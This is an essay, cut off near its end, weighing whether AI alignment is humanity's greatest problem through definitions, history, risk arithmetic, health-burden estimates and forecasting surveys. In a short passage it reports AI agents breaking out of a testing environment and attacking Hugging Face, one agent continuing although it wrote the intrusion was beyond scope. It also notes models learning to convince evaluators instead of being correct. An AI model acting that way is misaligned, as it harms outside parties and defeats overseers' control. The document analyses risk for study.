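# Is AI alignment humanity's greatest outstanding problem?

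## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Some researchers argue that this work matters more than anything else people could be doing. They expect that someone will eventually build AI that outperforms people at the things that give people power over the world. They think humanity could permanently lose everything if such a system pursues the wrong goals, but that a system with the right goals could help with disease, war and most other troubles. Other researchers think that the danger is remote or that alignment is the wrong remedy for it, and a few doubt that alignment is a single problem.

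### Alignment and misalignment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) surveys the science with guidance from more than 30 countries and international bodies. It defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. The relevant intentions may be those of the developers, the users, a community or society as a whole, depending on the context. The argument that alignment is the top priority depends mostly on the narrow version, where the intentions are those of the developers or users.

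Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the idea. Researchers trained an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still navigate the game, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training didn't distinguish between them, and the agent learned the unintended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Misalignment can also arise when developers reward something that only approximates what they want. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

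By 2026 there were cases of misalignment outside the laboratory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face as a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that breaking into outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that it would continue because the task was impossible and the other agents were doing it.

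Definitions vary more than this suggests. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the researchers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a system's goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view, while Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a fault in the system's objectives. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a looser usage, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Aligning AI then just means making it better at tasks. Every AI company works on that, so anyone who uses the word this way could hardly call alignment neglected.

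The word "intend" also poses a problem because, as Großmann points out, people can easily reconstruct an intention after the fact. If every harmful result counts as unintended, misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it. To use the term properly, one has to specify the intended goal before looking at what the system does.

### Advanced AI and the two sizes of catastrophe

The claim concerns AI far more capable than the coin-collecting agent. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, persuasion, strategy and breaking into computers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".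 The better-known term "artificial general intelligence" usually covers nearly all cognitive tasks, so a system that fails at many office tasks might not qualify, but it could still be advanced by the definition used here.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) makes permanence the test. A conventional world war or a decade-long Nazi-style regime would be horrible, but Bostrom calls both "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. Extinction alone is a poor definition for two reasons. First, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will inevitably end humanity, so the concern is early extinction. Second, people might survive an existential catastrophe. If an AI system took permanent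 control of the world and kept some humans in comfort with no say in anything, humanity would have lost most of its future without dying out.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, at least 10% in the main forecasting studies, but not necessarily everyone. Authors use very different thresholds, so two similar percentages may describe very different risks. In September 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported two estimates of 10% in the same article. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimated the chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. In a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts estimated the chance that AI causes over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, some 800 times the MIT report's threshold for deaths, and financial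 losses alone could meet that report's criteria.

### Three readings of "greatest problem"

People who call alignment the greatest problem may mean any of the following:

- It carries the largest expected loss: how bad the outcome would be, multiplied by how likely it is.
- It has the highest marginal priority: the next unit of money or work does more good there than anywhere else. This depends on the scale of the problem, and also on its tractability (how much progress extra effort buys) and its neglectedness (how little effort people are making already).
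- It comes first in order: other problems depend on it, so people must solve it before them.

Two hypothetical dangers show how these can differ. Danger A has a 10% chance of ending humanity this century. Thousands of people already work on it, and another $100 million would lower the chance to 9.999%. Danger B has a 1% chance of ending humanity, almost nobody works on it, and the same $100 million would lower the chance to 0.9%. The expected loss from A is ten times that from B, but the money would do a hundred times more good if spent on B, because it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.001. Now suppose that all work on both dangers relies on an international inspectorate that is about to run out of money. Keeping it open would then come first, even though its closure would kill nobody directly.

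Defenders of the claim tend to mean all three at once, though the evidence for each is different. Alignment's marginal priority can fall as more money and talent go into it, even if the danger stays the same. The most ambitious of the three is that alignment must be solved before other problems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the economic system must be aligned with human values before AI can be, because people building AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth. That argument may be too quick, since a company in such an economy could still train a system towards other goals, though competition would make this costly. But it has the same form as the argument for putting alignment first, and only one of the two can be right about the order.

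### How the claim arose

The oldest part of the claim comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition contains what people now call the alignment problem. Good still wanted the machine built soon, and the paper begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

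For decades this remained speculation. Burden recalls that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two later enthusiasts for runaway machine progress, at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the coming "singularity" to belief in the Rapture.

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the speculation into an argument about priorities. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, which at first meant to build safe advanced AI, later moved to studying the dangers, and in 2012 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Oxford University Press published his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) in a collection on global catastrophes. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) reported that he could find no major works to cite on the subject. He argued that people underestimate how much good or harm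 intelligence can do. He thought AI might wipe out humanity, but might also be "the powerful solution to other existential risks", which humanity could overlook by mistake. He also worried that the "presently tiny" group of people who dealt with existential risks would give AI too little attention. The draft therefore already combined three reasons to prioritize AI, namely high stakes, a link to all the other risks, and neglect.

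Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. Brundage's (2015) review follows the book's subtitle and divides the book into paths to superintelligence, dangers and strategies. The book's best-known illustration is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and fends off its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden thinks the publicity may have helped bring in the research and funding that followed. The title of Bostrom (2011), *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, however, applies the superlative to preventing existential catastrophes of every kind, not only those caused by AI.

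A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its text, which says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, which explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Defenders of the alignment claim often rely on the statement, but it is much weaker than what they need, because it calls for "a" priority alongside two others and does not mention alignment. Someone who ranked AI third, behind pandemics and nuclear war,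 could have signed it in good faith.

### The greatest risk and the greatest problem

*Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat". Musk is ranking dangers, while someone who calls alignment the greatest problem is ranking work to be done, and neither ranking follows from the other.

Even if Musk is right, the danger might come mainly from people using AI systems that obey them. NDTV lists AI-assisted biological and nuclear weapons, the centralisation of power and the spread of false information among the harms that experts fear. A system that designs a pathogen on a general's orders is aligned with that general. Yudkowsky's draft distinguishes technical failure, in which the system does not work the way its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which the makers have tried to build the wrong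 thing, so that nobody benefits even if they succeed. Alignment in the narrow sense addresses only technical failure.

Conversely, someone could think a pandemic is more likely than misaligned AI to kill a billion people this century and still put alignment first, reasoning that a well-aligned superintelligence would stop the pandemic.

### Who asserts it and who denies it in late 2026

MIRI comes closest to asserting the whole claim. In the 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, it calls extinction from AI "a live possibility" and says that the only reasonable response is to stop developing AI until someone has solved the alignment problem. This makes alignment a precondition for further AI development, although MIRI's immediate demand is a halt. Hinton also sees AI design as the remedy, telling interviewers that people must work out how to build AI that does not want to get rid of them. Jacob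 Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", and NDTV reports that many of his colleagues have since voiced similar views. Coxon's statement is about the risk from AI and leaves open whether alignment is the answer.

People who deny the claim do so for different reasons. Broad and Metz (2026) interviewed several of them for the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, disputes the size of the danger. Asked to compare an AI escaping a laboratory and killing millions with a virus doing the same, he said "the worry is the virus". OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their testing environment before attacking Hugging Face, but no AI had killed millions, and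 that was the risk Etzioni was ranking.

Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, and Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, object that people who hold this belief settled on a story before modern AI existed and have interpreted events through it ever since. An old belief can still be true, so the objection does not refute Good or Yudkowsky, but it is a fair reason to ask believers what evidence would change their minds.

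Großmann objects to the remedy. He argues that alignment has no stable target, that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions, and that even aligned systems can do serious harm when they interact with each other and with human institutions. He grants that alignment is still an important way to control risk. His argument weakens the case for treating alignment as a problem to solve first, once and for all, much more than it weakens the case for spending the next million dollars on it.

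Bengio and colleagues take an intermediate position. In February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of escaping human control. They described alignment as an open scientific problem but did not rank it against other problems.

In its full form, with all three readings of "greatest" in play, the claim rests on four things:

1. A high probability of catastrophe. Misaligned advanced AI has to be likely enough, and bad enough, for its expected loss to exceed that of pandemics, nuclear war and the other candidates.
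2. Subsumption. Advanced AI, once built, has to decide how the other existential risks turn out; otherwise alignment is one large problem among several and has no claim to come first.
3. Institutional inadequacy. Governments and companies have to be failing to respond in proportion to the danger, or the work would get done without anyone singling it out.
4. Useful work left to do. Extra money and effort have to buy real progress on alignment, and more good than they would buy elsewhere.

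## Ways of ranking existential risks, and why they disagree

Two people can agree on the probability of every catastrophe and still rank the catastrophes differently. To rank them by expected loss, they have to decide how separate risks combine, whose losses to count and how far into the future to look. These choices can move misaligned AI far up or down the list.

### How risks combine

Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so if the risks are independent, its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. With two risks of probability a and b, the chance of survival is (1 − a)(1 − b). Eliminating the first risk raises this to 1 − b, a gain of a(1 − b).

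In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from misaligned AI at roughly 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics at roughly one in thirty, or 3.3%. Together, these risks leave humanity an 87% chance of survival. Removing the AI risk raises that to 96.7%, a gain of 9.7 percentage points, while removing the pandemic risk raises it to 90%, a gain of 3 points. Removing the AI risk therefore does about 3.2 times as much good. The AI risk was already three times as large, so multiplying the survival chances barely changes the comparison.

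If humanity faces two independent existential risks, one of 90% and one of 10%, its chance of survival is 9%. Removing the 90% risk raises this to 90%, a gain of 81 points, whereas removing the 10% risk raises it to 10%, a gain of one point. The larger risk is only nine times the smaller, but removing it does 81 times as much good. The extra factor of nine arises because protection against one risk is only useful if humanity survives the other. If people remove only the 10% risk, the 90% risk will probably kill everyone anyway. The ratio is also 81 if people halve each risk instead of removing it.

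A pessimist therefore has a stronger reason than an optimist to concentrate on one risk. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 90% should expect work on a 10% pandemic risk to add very little to humanity's chances. If they instead put the AI risk at 10% and the pandemic risk at 3.3%, they should value removing the pandemic risk almost a third as much as removing the AI risk. These comparisons leave out the cost of reducing each risk, which also affects marginal priority.

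The calculation also assumes that the two risks are independent. If both stem from the same weakness, such as governments' inability to cooperate, they will tend to occur in the same possible futures. Ord points out that this makes the larger risk matter even more. In the extreme case, the smaller risk occurs only in futures where the larger one would have occurred too, so removing the smaller one does not reduce the total risk.

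People don't find any of this intuitive. The philosopher Adam Elga, with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, gave participants a fixed budget to divide among several independent existential risks. In one example, the three risks were 98%, 91% and 57%, which left less than a 0.08% chance of surviving them all. Compared with the division that would maximise overall survival, participants on average spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the deadliest risks.

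Elga and his co-authors illustrate the mistake with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project is better, although the second looks far better because it adds 40 percentage points instead of five. The first gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both catastrophes (9% of 40%), while the second gives it 3.2% (4% of 80%). They contrast this with grocery shopping, where people are fairly good at choosing items by price per ounce. The value of reducing one existential risk, however, depends on all the others. Elga and his co-authors suggest showing decision makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

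When Elga posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that the real chance of surviving the near future is close to 100%. If no risk exceeds 10%, the total gain is nearly the sum of the separate reductions, and people can compare projects one at a time with little error. Elga largely agreed. He calculated that a small improvement against a danger with a 90% survival chance adds 10% more to overall survival than the same improvement against a danger with a 99% survival chance. If the survival chance is 80%, the improvement adds about 24% more than in the 99% case. He also noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, where he says the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are near zero.

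So the experiment found a real error, but one that matters little unless some risk is well above 10%. People who put the risk from AI at 10% have to justify concentrating on it mainly by the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it, while people who put it at 90% can rely much more on the arithmetic.

### Counting only people now alive

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 10% chance of extinction means up to 800 million expected deaths among them, and a 0.4% chance means up to 32 million. The numbers would be lower if extinction came late in the century, because many of these people would already have died of other causes.

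Over 75 years, 800 million deaths would be nearly 11 million a year, roughly as many as cancer causes now. Someone who cares only about the living could reasonably rank a danger of that size near the top. At 0.4%, the total is about 32 million deaths, or 430,000 a year, which is fewer than malaria causes, and other dangers can easily rank above it. A pandemic with a 10% chance of killing one person in twenty has 40 million expected deaths, although 95% of humanity would survive it.

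Extinction has no special status under this way of counting, because the death of the last billion people is exactly as bad as the death of the first billion. Derek Parfit disputed this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and civilisation might then last for a very long time.

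### Counting future generations

Bostrom put numbers on this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10^16 future lives of about a century each. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom concludes that people who want to do good for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under that rule, an ordinary disaster can rank as high as an existential risk only by making an existential catastrophe more likely, however many people it kills.

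Ord also argues from the size of the future in *The Precipice*, but he thinks people have a duty to earlier generations too, who left them projects that no single generation could finish. A reader who doubts that merely possible people matter could still accept that duty, although it's hard to see how to quantify it and compare it with the harm from malaria.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people count and asks how many of them to expect. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

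v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of getting through this century rises by fr. If humanity does get through, it has the value of this century plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is

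fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out. When it is high, there is more danger to remove, but humanity can also expect a shorter future afterwards, and the two effects offset each other exactly. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5v. At a risk of 2%, the future is worth 49v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5v. The gain in both cases is half of one century's value. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only v, which is a great deal of good but far less than 10^16 lives.

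Believing that every century is dangerous does not support the astronomical figures, because the more dangerous each century is, the less future there is to save.

Those figures hold again only if risk falls steeply after the present period. Suppose this century's risk is r and every later century's risk is only q. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth v/q, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains frv/q. If r is 20% and q is one in 100,000, the gain is 20,000fv. If q is 1%, it is only 20fv. The fall also has to come soon. If risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before dropping to one in 100,000, the gain is about 2,700fv. If it stays there for fifty centuries, the gain is about 1.4fv, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the risk fell.

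The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that humanity is living through a short period of exceptional danger. Ord's title refers to such a period. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for believing the hypothesis.

Misaligned AI may be a transition risk, which humanity runs once while it develops the technology. Total risk would then fall after the transition. But if AI poses a 10% risk this century only, and everything else poses a one-in-thirty risk every century, removing the AI risk would be worth only about 2.9v. For a much larger gain, the other risks have to fall too. The usual reason for expecting this is that an aligned superintelligence would deal with them, so this way of ranking alignment first depends heavily on the subsumption argument.

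Defenders of the astronomical figures can reply that later centuries may be worth more than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the gain becomes fv/r. This growth helps optimists more than pessimists, since the gain is 5fv at a risk of 20% and 500fv at a risk of 0.2%.

I find a reply from uncertainty more convincing.

Nobody can be sure that the risk will stay constant for thousands of centuries. If there is a 1% chance that it falls from 20% to one in 100,000 after this century, that possibility alone contributes 200fv. The weakness of this reply is that it lets a small chance of an enormous future outweigh almost everything else, and many people distrust any argument of that form.

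### A public-health measure

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health measured AI, obesity and smoking on the same scale. The Lancet published its report in October 2026. According to the World Health Summit's session page, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the 35 commissioners measured "cumulative expected amenable" disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) from 2025 to 2100. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. "Amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss, which the commissioners estimated as the difference between a plausible worst and a plausible best scenario for each threat.

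HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* lists three criteria a threat had to meet to count as catastrophic: it had to be able to cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and policy had to be able to make a real difference. A billion DALYs is about the toll of two pandemics on the scale of Covid-19, according to Portfolio's *A mesterséges intelligenciától a néma gyilkosokig* (2026), a Hungarian account of the method. The commissioners left out heart disease because it already gets political attention and money, and asteroids because an impact within 75 years is very unlikely. A large danger can therefore be missing from the list of 17.

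For most threats the commissioners could build models from historical data. No AI catastrophe or full-scale nuclear war has ever happened, so for those two they multiplied estimated probabilities by estimated harm. Portfolio reports that they drew on a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI researcher 3%. It gives these totals:

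| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Low education | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Conventional armed conflict | 7.71 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the losses from AI and obesity as about the same, but the obesity figure is more than twice as large. Even the low end of the uncertainty range for obesity, 19.5 billion in beppegrillo.it's *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, is well above the AI figure.

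The nuclear total corresponds to 133 million avoidable deaths. The commissioners got this figure by multiplying a far larger death toll by a low probability so, as Portfolio explains, it isn't a forecast of how many people a nuclear war would kill.

A rough calculation shows how much the AI total depends on whose forecasts one uses. The average person is in their early thirties. Health statisticians have used an ideal lifespan of 86.6 years, so immediate extinction would take about 55 years from each person, or 440 billion DALYs in total. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 0.4% gives 1.8 billion, while the AI researchers' 3% gives 13 billion. The Commission's calculation differs because it compares two scenarios and includes catastrophes short of extinction. But switching from the superforecasters' forecast to the AI researchers' would move AI extinction risk from about the level of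 climate change in the table to nearly the level of income inequality.

Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the commissioners say people should not read the figures as a ranking. According to CNN, an accompanying editorial in The Lancet also says the goal is to prompt action, not to rank threats. They have good reason for caution, because the obesity figure comes from decades of health records and the AI figure from forecasters' judgement. The threats also overlap, since a war can worsen malnutrition and inequality. Readers will probably still rank the 17 threats, because the figures share a common unit.

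The label "malicious use of AI" is misleading too. One pathway in the report, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", which is misalignment and doesn't require malicious use. The 10.4 billion also covers AI-designed pathogens and attacks on hospitals and banks, so it isn't an estimate for misalignment alone. Portfolio reports that the commissioners think screening orders for synthetic DNA could limit the danger from pathogens, but that conventional policy can do little about loss of control. An amenable-loss measure is therefore a poor guide to misalignment, because if policy can barely change the outcome, the best and worst scenarios will be close together even when the danger is great.

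DALYs are also a poor measure of the harm of extinction. *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions* (Campbell, 2025) examined the problem with this Commission in mind. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they affect who exists. The benefit of preventing DALYs therefore can't always be that particular people are healthier than they would have been. Campbell's example is the advice to delay pregnancy during the Zika epidemic, which led to healthier children being born but made no individual child healthier.

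Another possible aim is to bring the population closer to an ideal in which everyone reaches old age in full health, but Campbell shows that this has strange results. Suppose treating a couple's infertility prevents 5 DALYs for them, and their child lives to 80. The child dies 6.6 years short of the ideal, which adds 6.6 DALYs, so the treatment counts as doing net harm. By the same reasoning, extinction would prevent all future ill health, because nobody would be left to fall short of the ideal.

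Campbell argues that only a simpler justification captures what is at stake in extinction, which is that health policy should maximise healthy years of life, including those of people who would not otherwise exist. Some will dislike this because it credits a health programme merely for increasing the population. It also raises again the question of how long humanity would otherwise last.

Assumptions about how much future life is at stake can reverse the ranking of AI and obesity, even if the forecasts stay the same. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4%. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, removing that risk would save more than 100,000 times as many years of life as the 23.1 billion at stake in obesity. Under Thorstad's assumption of constant risk, with the rate set at 20% per century and the population at 8 billion, removing the AI risk would save at most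 16 billion years, so obesity would rank higher.

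## Estimates of how likely each catastrophe is

Ranking dangers by expected loss requires a probability for each. The worst have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probabilities by counting past cases. The figures people use are judgements, and they differ by a factor of thousands.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that various dangers will each cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. He gives 1 in 10 for misaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. His other main estimates, reproduced in EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord*, are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He puts the total risk, including from unforeseen dangers, at 1 in 6.

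These are Ord's personal judgements, based on the research for his book. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers should not take them as completely objective or precise, because "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, AI could be at 3.3% and engineered pandemics at 10%, which would swap the top two. Nuclear war would still be far behind, since Ord puts its risk at a hundredth of AI's.

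A much smaller risk might still deserve more attention than it gets, but *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that the size of the estimates matters, because Ord's claim that humanity is living through a time of perils needs high estimates to support it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict uncertain events, sought estimates from many people who had reasons to be careful, rather than relying on one author's judgement. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 forecasters included 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general (Karger, 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

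The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, discussed them again in mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute paid prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted this best got the highest scores.

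Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median forecasts alongside Ord's figures. "Extinction" here means fewer than 5,000 people are left, and "catastrophe" means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
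| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The pathogen forecasts come from a survey held after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that discussing such weapons in detail could help someone build one.

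The experts were more pessimistic. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 12% chance of catastrophe. For all causes, the median expert gave 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, so the experts' extinction figure for engineered pathogens must also have been below 3%.

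Both groups therefore put AI first for extinction, as Ord did for existential catastrophe. They agree much less about the other risks. Ord thought engineered pandemics over 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction. Ord put AI at 100 times the nuclear risk and superforecasters put it at about five times, so the table doesn't support Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural dangers.

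Superforecasters rate nuclear war the most likely cause of catastrophe, with nearly twice the probability they give AI. For someone who counts only people now alive, which of the two is the greater worry depends on how many people a typical catastrophe kills. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' numbers imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. AI's total is higher because they give it a larger chance of killing everyone. If such catastrophes kill 20% on average, the totals are 58 million for AI and 69 million for nuclear war. The totals are equal at about 14%. Someone who also counts future generations would put AI first in either case, because extinction then accounts for most of the expected loss.

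So a superforecaster could accept that AI is the greatest threat to humanity's existence but deny that it is the greatest threat to people alive today. An AI expert who gave the median answers would have much less reason to make that distinction.

In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers. They also divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters gave nuclear war more of the $50 billion after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear war deserved more money overall but that AI was more underfunded at the time. So even people who put AI's extinction risk below 1% gave some support to prioritizing it for extra resources. But the answers date from 2022,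 and participants divided money only by danger, so they could have meant AI's share for something other than alignment.

### Surveys of AI researchers and newer forecasts

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, far more than the 30 or so who forecast AI risk in the tournament. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was therefore below 10% on one wording and at least 10% on another. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

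According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's two types of question that mentioned extinction covered 97% and 95% of respondents, although critics had suspected that only a handful answered them. The group assigned individual questions at random, so the people who received each one were a fair sample of everyone who took part. They may not be a fair sample of everyone invited, because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. The survey also covered only AI, so its results can't show whether AI is more dangerous than pandemics or war.

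The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that answers new questions every few weeks or months. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about catastrophes, using the tournament's definition. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

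In the rapid scenario, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share is roughly 30%. So whether AI is the greatest danger in these forecasts depends heavily on how fast it improves.

The same estimates give little support to the idea that advanced AI will remove the other dangers. In the rapid scenario, about 5 percentage points of risk come from causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and other causes again contribute about 5 points. Medians don't combine exactly like this, but there is no sign that the typical expert expects rapid AI progress to make war or pandemics less deadly this century. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it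 is hard to imagine, while others treated the remaining dangers as independent of AI.

The panel's questions covered catastrophe but not extinction, so its forecasts don't update the tournament's extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%. The forecasts also don't show a consensus. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

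### What would change forecasters' minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The tournament was meant to produce agreement. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, writes that experts were supposed to bring knowledge, superforecasters were supposed to bring skill at prediction, and discussion was supposed to lead both to good answers.

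Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who already disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, each of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

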